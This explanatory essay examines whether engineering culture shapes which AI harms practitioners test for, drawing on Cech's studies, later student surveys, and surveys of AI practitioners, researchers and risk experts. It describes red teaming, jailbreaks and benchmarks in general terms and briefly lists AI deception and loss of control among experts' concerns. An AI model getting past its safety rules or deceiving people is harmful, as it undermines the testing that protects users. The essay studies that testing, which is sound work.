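# Does the professional culture of engineers shape which AI harms get tested for?

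## The claim, and the steps it depends on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them for harm before release, and usually afterwards too. They check, for instance, whether a chatbot will explain how to build a bomb, or whether a hiring tool scores women below equally qualified men. They can't test for every harm, so AI practitioners, the people who develop, test or deploy AI systems for a living, mostly choose which ones to test for. Most of them studied computer science, engineering or a related technical subject. Critics argue that this training teaches a particular view of what counts as a technical problem, and that harms outside that view go untested.

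*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to making the full argument about AI testing. It starts with social media platforms, which first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge which posts were harmful. Those employees found some harms obvious but failed to recognise others, and in particular underestimated what women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities faced online. Gillespie, Shaw and their two co-authors, all at Microsoft Research, fear that AI testing will repeat this problem, because a company's in-house testers may know little about language, history, law or ethics and their employers do not reward such knowledge. They argue by analogy and say that they are not drawing on any particular empirical study.

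The claim has four steps:

1. Engineering education or engineering work instils certain values.
2. Those values set which harms AI practitioners rank highest.
3. The ranking decides which tests they build.
4. Other people, given the same system, would have found different failures.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. An engineer might leave university indifferent to inequality and still rank discrimination first because a customer has just sued the company over it. A team might rank discrimination first but spend the year on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) because they are easy to count. If sociologists would have missed the same fault, the engineers' values made no difference. The last step is also easy to overstate, because a different team may find different failures without finding more of them. A tester who notices a slur in a regional dialect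 may miss a security hole. Nobody appears to have followed a group of people from their degrees to the tests they later ran, so the evidence has to come from studies of single steps.

### How people test AI systems for harm

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. With a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, a tester picks a type of harm, writes a prompt or conversation meant to bring it out, and records the output. A rater then judges whether the output is harmful. One person can do both jobs, as several hundred crowdworkers did for the AI company Anthropic after it told them to "make the AI behave badly". Each distinct way the system goes wrong is called a failure mode, and the developer tries to prevent it by retraining the model or adding a filter. Testers may be employees, contractors or volunteers; Gillespie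 and colleagues describe a 2023 hacking conference at which more than 2,000 people took part. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists how companies select testers, and what blind spots result, among its open questions for other researchers. Software can also generate the attacks, though a person still has to decide what it should look for.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts with a scoring rule, which anyone can run on any model. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, holds 100,000 prompts taken from web text. The model continues each one, and an automatic classifier scores how toxic the result is. These scores are easy to produce and compare, but they depend on a definition of "toxic" that is built into the classifier in advance. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for new kinds of AI evaluation, contrasts such static tests with red teaming,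 which can imitate real use. In practice the two overlap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how practitioners collect attack prompts into public datasets, which other teams then reuse unchanged, along with the creators' idea of harm.

That idea often takes the form of a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm into which testers sort what they find. According to *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, teams often use taxonomies and descriptions of likely attackers to decide which harms to look for and which users to consider. A harm missing from the list is unlikely to be tested for. Definitions of harm also vary. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare HarmBench, a dataset with a standard list of categories, with AdvBench, which defines harm as anything that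 breaks the model's own safety rules. They also cite a finding that language models assigned lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African-American English. Under AdvBench's definition, that would count as a failure only if the developer already had a rule against it. Developers often state the risks they considered in a model card, a short document published with a model to describe its uses and limits.

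An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In a typical case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a false statement by its customer-support chatbot. Researchers can compare such cases with the harms developers tested for and look for gaps. But the databases include only incidents that someone noticed and reported. If a hiring tool scores one group of applicants slightly too low, applicants who see only their own rejections are unlikely to notice the pattern.

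### Professional culture

Most of the theory behind the first step comes from the sociologist Erin Cech. A professional culture is an occupation's shared beliefs about what its work is, what counts as a good solution and what lies outside its job. In *The (Mis)Framing of Social Justice* (2013), Cech argues that engineering students absorb this culture through classes, laboratories and design teams. In her slides for her 2014 study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, she divides the part of the culture that concerns public welfare into three beliefs.

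The first is depoliticisation, the belief that engineering work can and should be separate from social and political questions. Cech argues that preferring a faster or cheaper design to a more sustainable one is already a social choice. The second is the ranking of technical skill above social skill, so that writing, communication and dealing with people count for less than mathematics. The third is meritocracy, the belief that success reflects talent and effort, and failure a lack of them. These beliefs support one another. For example, someone who raises inequality in an engineering class hears that it is off topic and, if she persists, that the inequality is fair.

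Cech wrote about engineers in general, but each belief could plausibly affect AI testing. A tester who sees engineering as separate from politics would treat a leaked password as a bug and a racial stereotype as a matter for the policy department. One who values technical skills above social ones would trust a score over interviews with users. One who believes in meritocracy might see a model that marks down applicants from poor districts as accurate. Glessmer (2025), writing about responsibility in engineering, quotes Cech's summary of the mechanism, in which public welfare considerations "get defined out of engineering problems".

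The theory is hard to test because Cech holds that the culture can persist even if engineers don't believe in it, as long as they go along with it and keep their private concerns out of their work. If so, a survey could find that engineers care as much about injustice as anyone else, and the culture could still shape their work. The evidence to look for would then be a difference between engineers' private concerns and their behaviour at work, such as an engineer who worries about discrimination but never proposes a test for it in a meeting.

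### Training, selection and who the engineers are

If engineers do hold distinctive values, socialisation or selection could explain why. Socialisation is a change in a person's values caused by training or work. Selection is a difference between occupations that exists because people with certain values choose to enter or leave them. Cech acknowledges in a footnote that people who believe in meritocracy may be more likely to choose science and engineering, but does not pursue the question.

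Large student surveys suggest that selection accounts for a good deal. In *Changing Minds*, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) used surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 US colleges, taken at entry and again at graduation. They compared students in different fields, holding constant their political views at entry, intended major and life goals. Studying engineering, health or education moved students about 0.06 standard deviations to the right relative to studying the natural sciences. For scale, the gap at entry between students from New York and Texas was 0.32 standard deviations.

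In their uncorrected figures, 20.7% of future engineering and mathematics graduates agreed at entry that racial discrimination was no longer a major problem in America, compared with 14.7% of future social science graduates. At graduation the shares were 18.6% and 10.1%, so six of the final 8.5 points of difference were already there at entry. Agreement fell in both groups, but less among the engineers and mathematicians. A study of that group alone would have found growing concern about discrimination and missed the widening gap.

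In *Does the Field of Study Influence Students' Political Attitudes?*, Fischer, Kauder and colleagues (2015) compared students in eight fields in Germany, including engineering, and attributed most of the differences to self-selection, with economics the notable exception. Both studies measured party-political attitudes, which are quite different from an engineer's sense of professional duty. Cech's 2014 survey did ask about duty and found that concern for public welfare fell during the degree, but it followed only engineering students. Cech acknowledges, in remarks reproduced on a page at UMBC, a university in Maryland, that young adults in general may simply grow more cynical.

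Whether practitioners arrived with certain values or acquired them later matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change those values, since a new curriculum does little about who enters the profession. It matters less for explaining which tests exist today, because both groups would rank harms in the same way.

Discipline also overlaps with gender, ethnicity and nationality, which many studies measure instead. In *Characterizing Data Scientists in the Real World* (2024), a survey of 116 people, 69% of the men had some training in computer science, compared with 41.1% of the women. Any comparison of computer scientists with other people in that sample is therefore partly a comparison of men with women. The *US AI Workforce Brief* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most workers in technical AI jobs were male and that their racial and ethnic make-up did not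 match the country's.

One of Cech's anecdotes has the same problem. In NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview for the magazine of the US engineers' society, she describes a computer science laboratory that was building software to teach autistic children to read facial expressions. When school students visited, several could not get it to work, and one said, correctly, that it did not work on black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on darker skin. Cech offers this as a failure of engineering culture, but the explanation could equally be that the team was all white. To separate the two explanations, one would want to compare a laboratory of white psychologists with an ethnically mixed laboratory of engineers.

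The two readings lead to different remedies. Gillespie and colleagues stress that Silicon Valley's engineers do not resemble the users of their products, which suggests hiring a wider range of engineers. Cech expects such hiring to help less, because women and minority engineers often adopt their colleagues' beliefs or keep quiet for fear of being marginalised. She also notes that engineering cultures differ between countries, so findings from American colleges may not apply to a test team in Seoul or Bangalore.

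Many AI practitioners hold degrees in computer science, mathematics or physics rather than engineering, so findings about engineering students may not apply to them. In *Overview & Outlook* (2026), by the US recruitment firm Burtch Works, computer science was the most common field among AI professionals, at only 34%. In Britain, Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) found that 35% of AI staff in responding organisations had joined as experienced professionals new to AI, so they had spent their formative working years outside it. Teaching is also changing. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) examined 66 undergraduate AI majors and found that more than a third require a course in AI ethics. Cech would doubt that a single course does much, since students learn to treat it as an extra.

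### Rival explanations

Even if the tests engineers run matched their values perfectly, that would not prove that their professional culture shapes which harms get tested for, because at least four other things could explain the match.

Employers have their own reasons to test for some harms and not others. Business customers want chatbots that do not make things up, and Gillespie and colleagues observe that the first company to offer reliable ones could capture the market. If employers' incentives determine what gets tested, a computer scientist who leaves a company for a government institute should start testing for different harms, while colleagues with different degrees at the same company should test for much the same ones. If professional culture determines it, the computer scientist should keep testing for much the same harms after the move, and the colleagues should test for different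 ones.

Ease of measurement is harder to separate from culture. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies with human subjects less, which fits the cultural account. But the most serious barriers for respondents were shortages of time, money and participants. It would help to see what happens when somebody publishes a valid measure of a neglected harm that takes little time or money to use. Practitioners should adopt it quickly if a lack of resources had been the obstacle, and ignore it if culture had been. One interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric," and a preference for whatever can be counted may itself be part of the culture, so even this test would not fully separate the two explanations.

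If law or publicity shapes which harms get tested for, testing should change soon after a new law or a scandal. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers of models that posed serious risks to national security, the economy or public health to share their red-team results with the government, which later rescinded the order. If testing for those risks grew under the order and shrank afterwards, while the developers' staff had the same training throughout, law explains the change better than training does. Similarly, if every company adds the same tests within months of a scandal, regardless of who works there, the staff's education explains little of the change.

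Finally, red teaming came to AI from the US military, whose officers played the Soviet side in Cold War exercises, by way of computer security. People in both fields look for an enemy. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, argue that because of these origins, red teaming neglects harms that need no attacker, such as a model reinforcing racial stereotypes. One could give nurses or teachers the same red-teaming instructions. If they also spend their time posing as attackers, the format is the cause. One could also look at what engineers test for when they use methods with no military past, such as bias audits. If the same harms are missing there, the format is not the cause. Comparing security specialists with other testers would settle less, because computer security is a technical occupation with its own culture, so either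 the format or the professional culture could explain the result.

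## How engineering education changes students' values

Most of the evidence that engineering education changes students' values comes from one group of students, who started their degrees in 2003. In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) surveyed 245 of them online every year for four years at four US colleges: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College (a women's college), and Olin College (which teaches only engineering). Her better-known 2014 article covers 326 students at the same colleges, and EdTech Magazine (2013) reported that she surveyed them again 18 months after graduation.

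Cech measured concern for public welfare in four ways. Three were single questions about what matters for a successful career, which she compared between the first and third years. The fourth, which she calls social consciousness, averages four questions about what mattered to the students personally, compared between the first and fourth years. In the 2010 paper every average fell:

| How important is... | Scale | First year | Later | Change |
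|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities (career) | 1–5 | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology (career) | 1–5 | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines (career) | 1–5 | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Improving society (personal) | 1–4 | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| Being active in my community (personal) | 1–4 | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
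| Helping promote racial understanding (personal) | 1–4 | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| Helping others who are in need (personal) | 1–4 | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

Students' concern with understanding how people use machines fell the most. This measure is also the closest to AI testing, since a tester who doesn't wonder how people will use a chatbot will miss harms that arise in ordinary use. Concern with professional and ethical responsibilities barely changed. In the 2014 sample, social consciousness fell from 2.94 to 2.74, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Cech told NSPE that she surveyed those who had gone into engineering jobs a third time, and that their concern was still below its first-year level on all four measures.

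Cech also asked students how much their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues, the humanities and social sciences, and the policy implications of engineering. The answers averaged a little under 3 ("somewhat important") on a four-point scale, compared with more than 3.7 for the foundations of mathematics and science. Students who saw less emphasis on the social side in their first year tended to show a larger decline in concern later. She concludes that the lack of emphasis caused the decline.

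The data don't quite show that. Cech controlled for college, so she was comparing students at the same college who had different impressions of it. Some may have been in different departments, which would support her argument. But a first-year student who already cares about poverty may notice every mention of it in a lecture, and may keep caring whatever the lecturers do. Perceived emphasis, gender and college together explained only about 6% of the variation in how much students' social consciousness changed.

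Olin and Smith had set out to emphasise ethics, but their graduates mostly didn't differ from MIT's. If the programmes themselves made the difference, they should have. In the 2014 figures in Cech's slides, Smith students rated professional and ethical responsibilities higher than MIT students who had started with similar answers. No other difference between MIT and the other three colleges was clearly larger than chance. Cech explains this by institutional and regulatory pressures that push all engineering programmes towards the same culture. She may be right, but in that case comparing engineering colleges with one another can't test the theory. Testing it would require a comparison with other fields, and Cech's analysis covers only engineering students.

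### What the questions measure

"Importance to a successful career" is an odd way to measure values. A third-year student back from an internship may give a lower rating because she has learned that employers don't pay for an understanding of how people use machines. In that case she has changed her mind about the job market, and she may well be right. The belief could still affect her work, but a change in employers' incentives would probably change it back. Students also specialise, and how people use machines matters less to someone who has decided to design bridges. First-year students rated all three items at about 4.3 out of 5, so the averages had much more room to fall than to rise.

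These objections apply less to the social consciousness questions, which were about what mattered to the student personally and where answers started nearer the middle of the scale. The 0.2-point fall in those answers is therefore the study's best evidence that values changed, even though the career questions showed larger changes. Another team has since repeated this part of the study.

### A repeat with a different result

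Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in 2015, 2017 and 2019. They put together four questions very close to Cech's, with "volunteering in my community", for example, in place of "being active in my community". Among the 278 students who answered both the first and last surveys, average social consciousness went from 2.97 to 2.95. Cech's students had started at almost the same level and dropped. (Her 2010 paper describes a four-point scale and her later slides a five-point one, so the matching starting points may be partly a coincidence.)

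The most obvious difference between the two studies is when they took place. Of the four personal questions Cech asked, the one on racial understanding showed the largest drop in importance to students between 2003 and 2007. Howland and colleagues found that the same item gained importance between 2015 and 2019, and they point to the 2016 election and the national argument about race. If national events can change students' answers this much, some of the decline Cech found may also have come from outside the classroom. The colleges differed too. More than half of the students in Cech's 2014 paper attended MIT, while the later study included a religious university and no elite university comparable to MIT.

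Survey dropout could also have hidden a decline in the later study. Of the 757 students who answered the first survey, only 226 answered all three. Howland and colleagues found that the students who stayed had given much the same answers in 2015 as those who left. But students who lost interest in ethics during the degree may also have stopped answering surveys about it, and comparing their first answers would not detect this.

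Each result could be right for a different generation. Someone who was 18 in 2003 is now about 41, and may be managing people who graduated in 2019. The older group could still influence AI testing, because managers have a say in which tests get time and money.

Howland and colleagues asked students about engineers' duties rather than repeating the career questions on which Cech found her largest declines, and the answers moved in the opposite direction to Cech's. By the last survey, more students rejected the statement that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. More also rejected the idea that users are entirely responsible for surprising and risky uses of new technologies, which is a fairly direct test of whether future developers think they share responsibility for misuse.

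One result does fit Cech's theory. Students rated seven considerations in engineering work, and in all three surveys health and safety came first, technical considerations second, ethical third and social last. An engineer with that ranking would presumably check a chatbot for dangerous medical advice before checking it for stereotypes. Howland and colleagues caution that "social" is a vague word, which may have lowered its rating. More importantly, the students already put social considerations last in the first survey, a few weeks after they arrived, so four years of engineering education didn't create that ranking, though they didn't change it either.

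The same team measured moral disengagement, a psychologists' term for the ways people excuse their own bad behaviour. Students rated how far they agreed with 24 statements, and the average total hardly changed, from 48.7 to 48.4 on a scale from 24 to 120. This result is compatible with Cech's "culture of disengagement", which has little in common with moral disengagement beyond the word. The statements concern fighting, stealing, teasing and cheating, for example "Sharing test questions is just a way of helping your friends", so a student could lose all interest in racial inequality without agreeing with them any more than before.

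The total stayed flat, but when members of the team looked separately at eight kinds of excuse in 274 students, they found that three had changed. Students became less inclined to blame victims or to spread blame across a group, but more inclined to think that people under pressure aren't responsible for what they do. That last change could matter in a company where a manager is pressing staff to meet a release deadline, although the questions were not about work.

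A third study may eventually help decide between the first two. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, planned yearly surveys from autumn 2025 at five campuses of California State University, where half of undergraduates receive federal grants for low-income students and only about a fifth are white. They are reusing Cech's questions word for word, including the career ones. So far they have published only the design, and a student who started in 2025 won't reach fourth year until 2028. They are surveying only engineering students, so they can show whether Cech's decline recurs but not whether engineering causes it.

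### Students who leave

Engineering education could change the profession's values without changing any student's values, if the students who care most about public welfare drop out. Cech's 2010 sample included only students who stayed in engineering, so she could not detect this kind of selection. Such selection doesn't explain the decline she found, though, because she compared the same people at different times.

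In *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, Bielefeldt (2017) examined whether students who most wanted to help society through their work were more likely to leave engineering. She scored new engineering students at one large public university on this motivation and later checked who was still in engineering. Among 2011 entrants, 45% of the high scorers had left, compared with 28% of the rest. Among 2012 entrants, the figures were 44% and 34%. Neither gap was statistically significant. The gap was smaller or slightly reversed among 2014 and 2015 entrants, whom she had followed for only a year or two.

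Earlier interviews with 34 students at four institutions had suggested a stronger version of the same pattern. Seven of the ten who had chosen engineering mainly to help disadvantaged people left within three years, compared with about one in six of the others. But none of those who gave their reasons had left solely because engineering offered too few chances to help. They also mentioned dull courses, unsupportive staff and a lack of choice.

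This evidence makes selection by exit plausible but unproven. It is also harder to apply to AI because Bielefeldt counted computer science as a non-engineering subject, so a socially minded student who switched from civil engineering to computer science was counted as leaving engineering. Some of those students may now be building AI systems.

### Computer science students

Computer science is the most common degree among AI professionals, so its students are more relevant here than civil engineering students. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared 982 students at or near graduation from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), 184 of them in computing. The most relevant measure is "professional connectedness", a sense of obligation to use one's professional skills to help others.

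Computing students scored lowest on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for gender, ethnicity and whether their parents had been to college, engineering students scored 0.36 points higher than computing students, students outside science and technology 0.38 higher, and science students 0.79 higher. The gap between computing and engineering was about as wide as the gap between men and women, with women scoring 0.34 points higher. Because the comparison between fields adjusts for gender, the larger share of men in computing does not by itself explain the gap.

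If concern for public welfare does influence testing, then, studies of engineers may understate the problem in AI. But this conclusion calls for caution because only 8.9% of the students Kreth and colleagues contacted gave usable answers. The researchers also surveyed each person only once, at the end, and they acknowledge that students may have brought these attitudes with them.

Some evidence suggests that engineering students' values differ before their courses have had much time to change them. Howland and colleagues cite a survey at five US institutions in which environmental engineering students were more socially concerned than civil engineering students, who were more concerned than mechanical engineering students. The gaps were widest in the first year, but if the courses had produced them, they should have been widest at the end of the degree. Frye and Streiner (2026) also found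 that early engineering students' beliefs about public welfare differed by gender, country of origin and religious participation.

### Ethics classes and working engineers

If a single ethics course can raise students' concern, it is easier to believe that four years of other courses could lower it. But *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students weigh ethics in their job searches, reports that most ethics courses are evaluated using students' own accounts of their satisfaction and awareness. In one set of courses it describes, 85% of students agreed that a guest lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. First-year computer science students who took an ethics module also reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in dealing with it. Only a few researchers have watched students apply what they learned in a realistic situation.

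Tests of moral reasoning give less encouraging results. In the trials that Howland and colleagues review, one video case study modestly improved scores on a standard test, but a semester-long ethics course and a shorter module did not improve them significantly. One graduate class improved on a test written for engineers but not on the general version. Researchers who retested 450 engineering students after two years found better moral reasoning and more volunteering, but also a greater likelihood of cheating. Moral reasoning scores are evidently a poor guide to behavior, which makes it hard to use them to predict which harms a future AI tester will look for.

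The most useful evidence about behaviour comes from practising engineers. Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, surveyed a representative sample of them in the US. Those who had learned about their public-welfare duties in engineering classes were more likely to understand those duties, to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on one that concerned them. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, by Goldenkoff and Cech, gives figures from a survey of more than 500 engineers, in which those with training were 30% more likely to have noticed an issue and 52% more likely to have acted. Nearly a third of the engineers in Cech and Finelli's sample said they had never had any such training.

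Noticing an issue matters most for testing, because nobody tests for a harm they haven't thought of. But the engineers were recalling classes they had taken years before, and those who care about ethics may remember an ethics class better than those who don't. Training at work or through professional societies made comparatively little difference, which counts against that explanation, because better recall should have inflated the apparent effect of every kind of training. The classes may instead have attracted people who were already concerned about ethics, since students can often choose an extra ethics course, while a company's compliance session is usually compulsory.

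A smaller survey of 120 employed engineers comes closer to testing Cech's idea that engineers treat public welfare as outside their job. Each engineer read one of four randomly assigned ethical dilemmas. Those who had received training as undergraduates were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work and felt better prepared to deal with such issues. The researchers randomised the dilemmas but not the training, so the same doubt about who takes ethics classes applies.

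Students can care about AI ethics without being trained in it. In interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university, most were deeply concerned about the ethical and public-welfare problems of AI, and a majority felt unprepared to handle them at work. They said that their courses often left AI ethics out or treated it as a "soft skill". This fits Cech's theory, which predicts that people will worry privately about things their training leaves outside the job, but the same pattern would appear if their lecturers had just run out of time to cover ethics.

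Researchers are developing better measures. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports a lack of comparable data on computing students' attitudes to these broader issues and proposes a standard questionnaire. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), the researchers tested the questionnaire on two samples, each with more than 460 students and professionals. If other universities adopt it, they could compare their courses and see whether computing students' answers change after they start work.

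### Socialisation or selection

To separate socialisation from selection, researchers need to survey students from several fields before they start their degrees and again at the end. Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in a project at Georgia Tech. For *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, they surveyed the 2017 intake about a month before the students' first semester and again near graduation in 2021. About 59% of the 124 students who completed both surveys were engineering students.

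Across the whole group, general social awareness stayed flat, while professional connectedness fell from 5.65 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The fall seems to have come late, because an earlier paper by the same researchers, *The impact of community engagement on undergraduate social responsibility attitudes* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), found no significant change in the cohort halfway through, although the sample was slightly different. Students also sorted ten stones into buckets to show what would guide their choice of career. Over the four years, the average number of stones for salary rose by about 0.4, while the number for helping others did not change significantly.

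Schiff and colleagues found that, among students with the same score before college, engineers finished 0.17 to 0.19 points lower than other students in overall social responsibility, about a third of a standard deviation. Without the adjustment for starting scores, the gap was 0.14 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This implies that the engineers were no less concerned than other students when they started college. If anything, they were slightly more concerned and then lost ground, which is consistent with socialisation.

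The study is small for one relied on so heavily. It compares roughly 73 engineers with 51 other students, all of whom had chosen a technical university, and includes only 124 of the 845 people who answered the first survey. The non-engineers also seem to include computer scientists, who were less concerned than engineers in Kreth and colleagues' larger sample. If so, a comparison with history or nursing students might have shown a wider gap. The gap might also have appeared earlier, since students who choose history over engineering probably differ from engineering students before they start.

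The much larger US surveys by Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer suggest a far smaller effect, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations in political views. But a degree could quite possibly change what students think engineers are for without changing their politics. Schiff and colleagues' interviews with 19 students suggest something like this. Most had become more aware of social problems, often through friends, family or the news, but felt less able to address them at work, in some cases after an internship. One said, "I constantly have to make business cases for ethics." In the survey, only 20% encountered such questions at least monthly in courses for their major, while 68% did so through their own reading and viewing.

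So the first step of the claim has partial support. Engineering and computing students seem to finish their degrees with a weaker sense of professional duty to the public than many other students, and at least some of that difference probably develops during the degree. The evidence for a general loss of concern is weaker, because the decline Cech found did not recur in the one close repeat of the study. The link between students' concern and their work seems to weaken more reliably. That may be what matters for testing, since a tester who worries about discrimination but sees it as somebody else's job won't test for it.

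No study yet separates the two explanations cleanly. A study could do this by following applicants who narrowly got into an oversubscribed computer science programme and those who narrowly missed and studied something else. Both groups would have wanted the same degree and had nearly the same grades, so any difference in their values four years later would be hard to attribute to selection.

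## Which harms AI practitioners and researchers say matter most

The second step of the claim is that professional culture determines which harms people who already work on AI rank highest. If so, they should rank technical qualities such as accuracy higher, and social ones such as fairness lower, than everyone else does. Several research teams have asked them since 2022, and the answers fit this prediction poorly.

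### Practitioners and the public

The first direct comparison came from Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. After excluding anyone who failed more than one attention check, they kept responses from 516 of the 743 people chosen to match the US population, 607 of 755 crowdworkers and 140 of 175 AI practitioners. Respondents first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12: safety, performance, privacy, accountability, transparency, fairness, autonomy, dignity, inclusiveness, solidarity, sustainability and social good. They then rated how much some of these mattered in particular cases, such as a clinic predicting disease or a streaming company recommending films, and said which value developers should favour when two conflicted.

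Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely, picking fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When fairness and performance conflicted, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners were more likely to favour fairness.

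These choices are nearly the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of the claim. If working on AI taught people to care whether a system works and ignore whom it harms, practitioners would have picked performance more often than the public and fairness less often. The engineering students in Howland and colleagues' surveys ranked social considerations last, but they were ranking them for engineering work in general, and probably few of them went on to build AI.

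Practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the public did, including fairness, which they had picked more often. Both results can be true because picking five values forces people to prioritize, while rating each value doesn't. A practitioner could put fairness first on her list and still think it matters only moderately in a loan system. So the survey gives some support to a different version of the claim, that AI practitioners care somewhat less than the public about ethical values in general but don't neglect the social ones in particular.

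Jakesch and colleagues adjusted the ratings for gender, race, age, education, politics and other factors. The remaining gap between practitioners and the public on fairness was about as wide as the gap between men and women, and only a third as wide as the gap between ratings for a bank's loan system and a film recommender. Crowdworkers also rated fairness lower than the public did, by about the same amount as practitioners, so some of the gap may come from how the researchers recruited each group. The privacy ratings are better evidence of a real difference, because crowdworkers rated privacy as highly as the public did and practitioners rated it lower.

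Most of the practitioners (156 of the original 175) answered an open call on Twitter, and the other 19 came from mailing lists at a large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about AI values probably care about them more than their colleagues do. If so, the survey overstates how often practitioners in general would pick fairness, and may understate how far their ratings fall below the public's. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Its four cases were systems for predicting disease, loan repayment, taste in films and interest in adverts, and practitioners might rank values differently for a chatbot.

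### Researchers' worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Of these, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% completed it, and 4,260 responses were usable. The respondents worked in 92 countries, 81% were men, and 77% had jobs at universities or research organisations.

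The team compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Given a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public next chose worse customer service, while the researchers chose reduced social contact.

Researchers and the public disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. Researchers seem to have much the same worries as other people but expect more benefits. That could still affect testing, because someone confident that a product will do good may accept a risk that others would want to check.

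Lists of harms can influence people's answers, so O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. No single worry dominated, and the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5% and privacy for 4.0%.

Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. That share depends partly on how the answers were sorted, since a separate category, with 4.0% of answers, covers whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control. The answers also date from mid-2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

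Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that describing the problem this way treats the technology and its makers as neutral and blames the users. This resembles depoliticisation, and a tester who thought this way might look harder for criminals who could exploit a model than for the model's effects on everyone else. But two thirds of the same researchers agreed that the creators of AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world effects. Ordinary people can also overuse AI or use it uncritically without any bad intent, so these researchers were not thinking only of attackers.

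An American survey allows a closer comparison of particular harms. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the polling organisation questioned 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults in the second half of 2024. These are the shares who were extremely or very concerned:

| Concern | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
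| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

Experts were as worried as the public about inaccurate information and bias, but much less worried about the other two harms. Inaccurate information and bias look like faults, since the system has given a wrong answer or treated somebody unfairly. A system can cause the other two harms while working exactly as its makers intended. This pattern would fit Cech's theory that engineers feel responsible for faults but not for wider social consequences.

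The experts may simply worry less about job losses because they expect fewer of them. Only 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues' results also don't fit the pattern well. The researchers they surveyed put reduced social contact fourth among the listed harms, and jobs were the fourth most common worry in their written answers.

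Pew's figures may also hide a disagreement among the experts. The sample came from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, of whom 12% responded. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, explains in *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that Pew deliberately included specialists in the business, social effects and ethics of AI as well as technical experts. The 55% who worried about bias could therefore include a larger share of the ethicists than of the engineers. Pew did not publish separate results for the two groups, which would have been the most useful figures for testing the claim.

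### Specialists in AI risk

People who study AI risk professionally disagree about which risks matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 of them between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. The panel considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and 79% of its members completed all three.

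Each expert also named the three risks that concerned them most for the next five years. The most common choices were:

- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- concentration of power (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%)
- the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's skill at deception or weapons design (21.6%)

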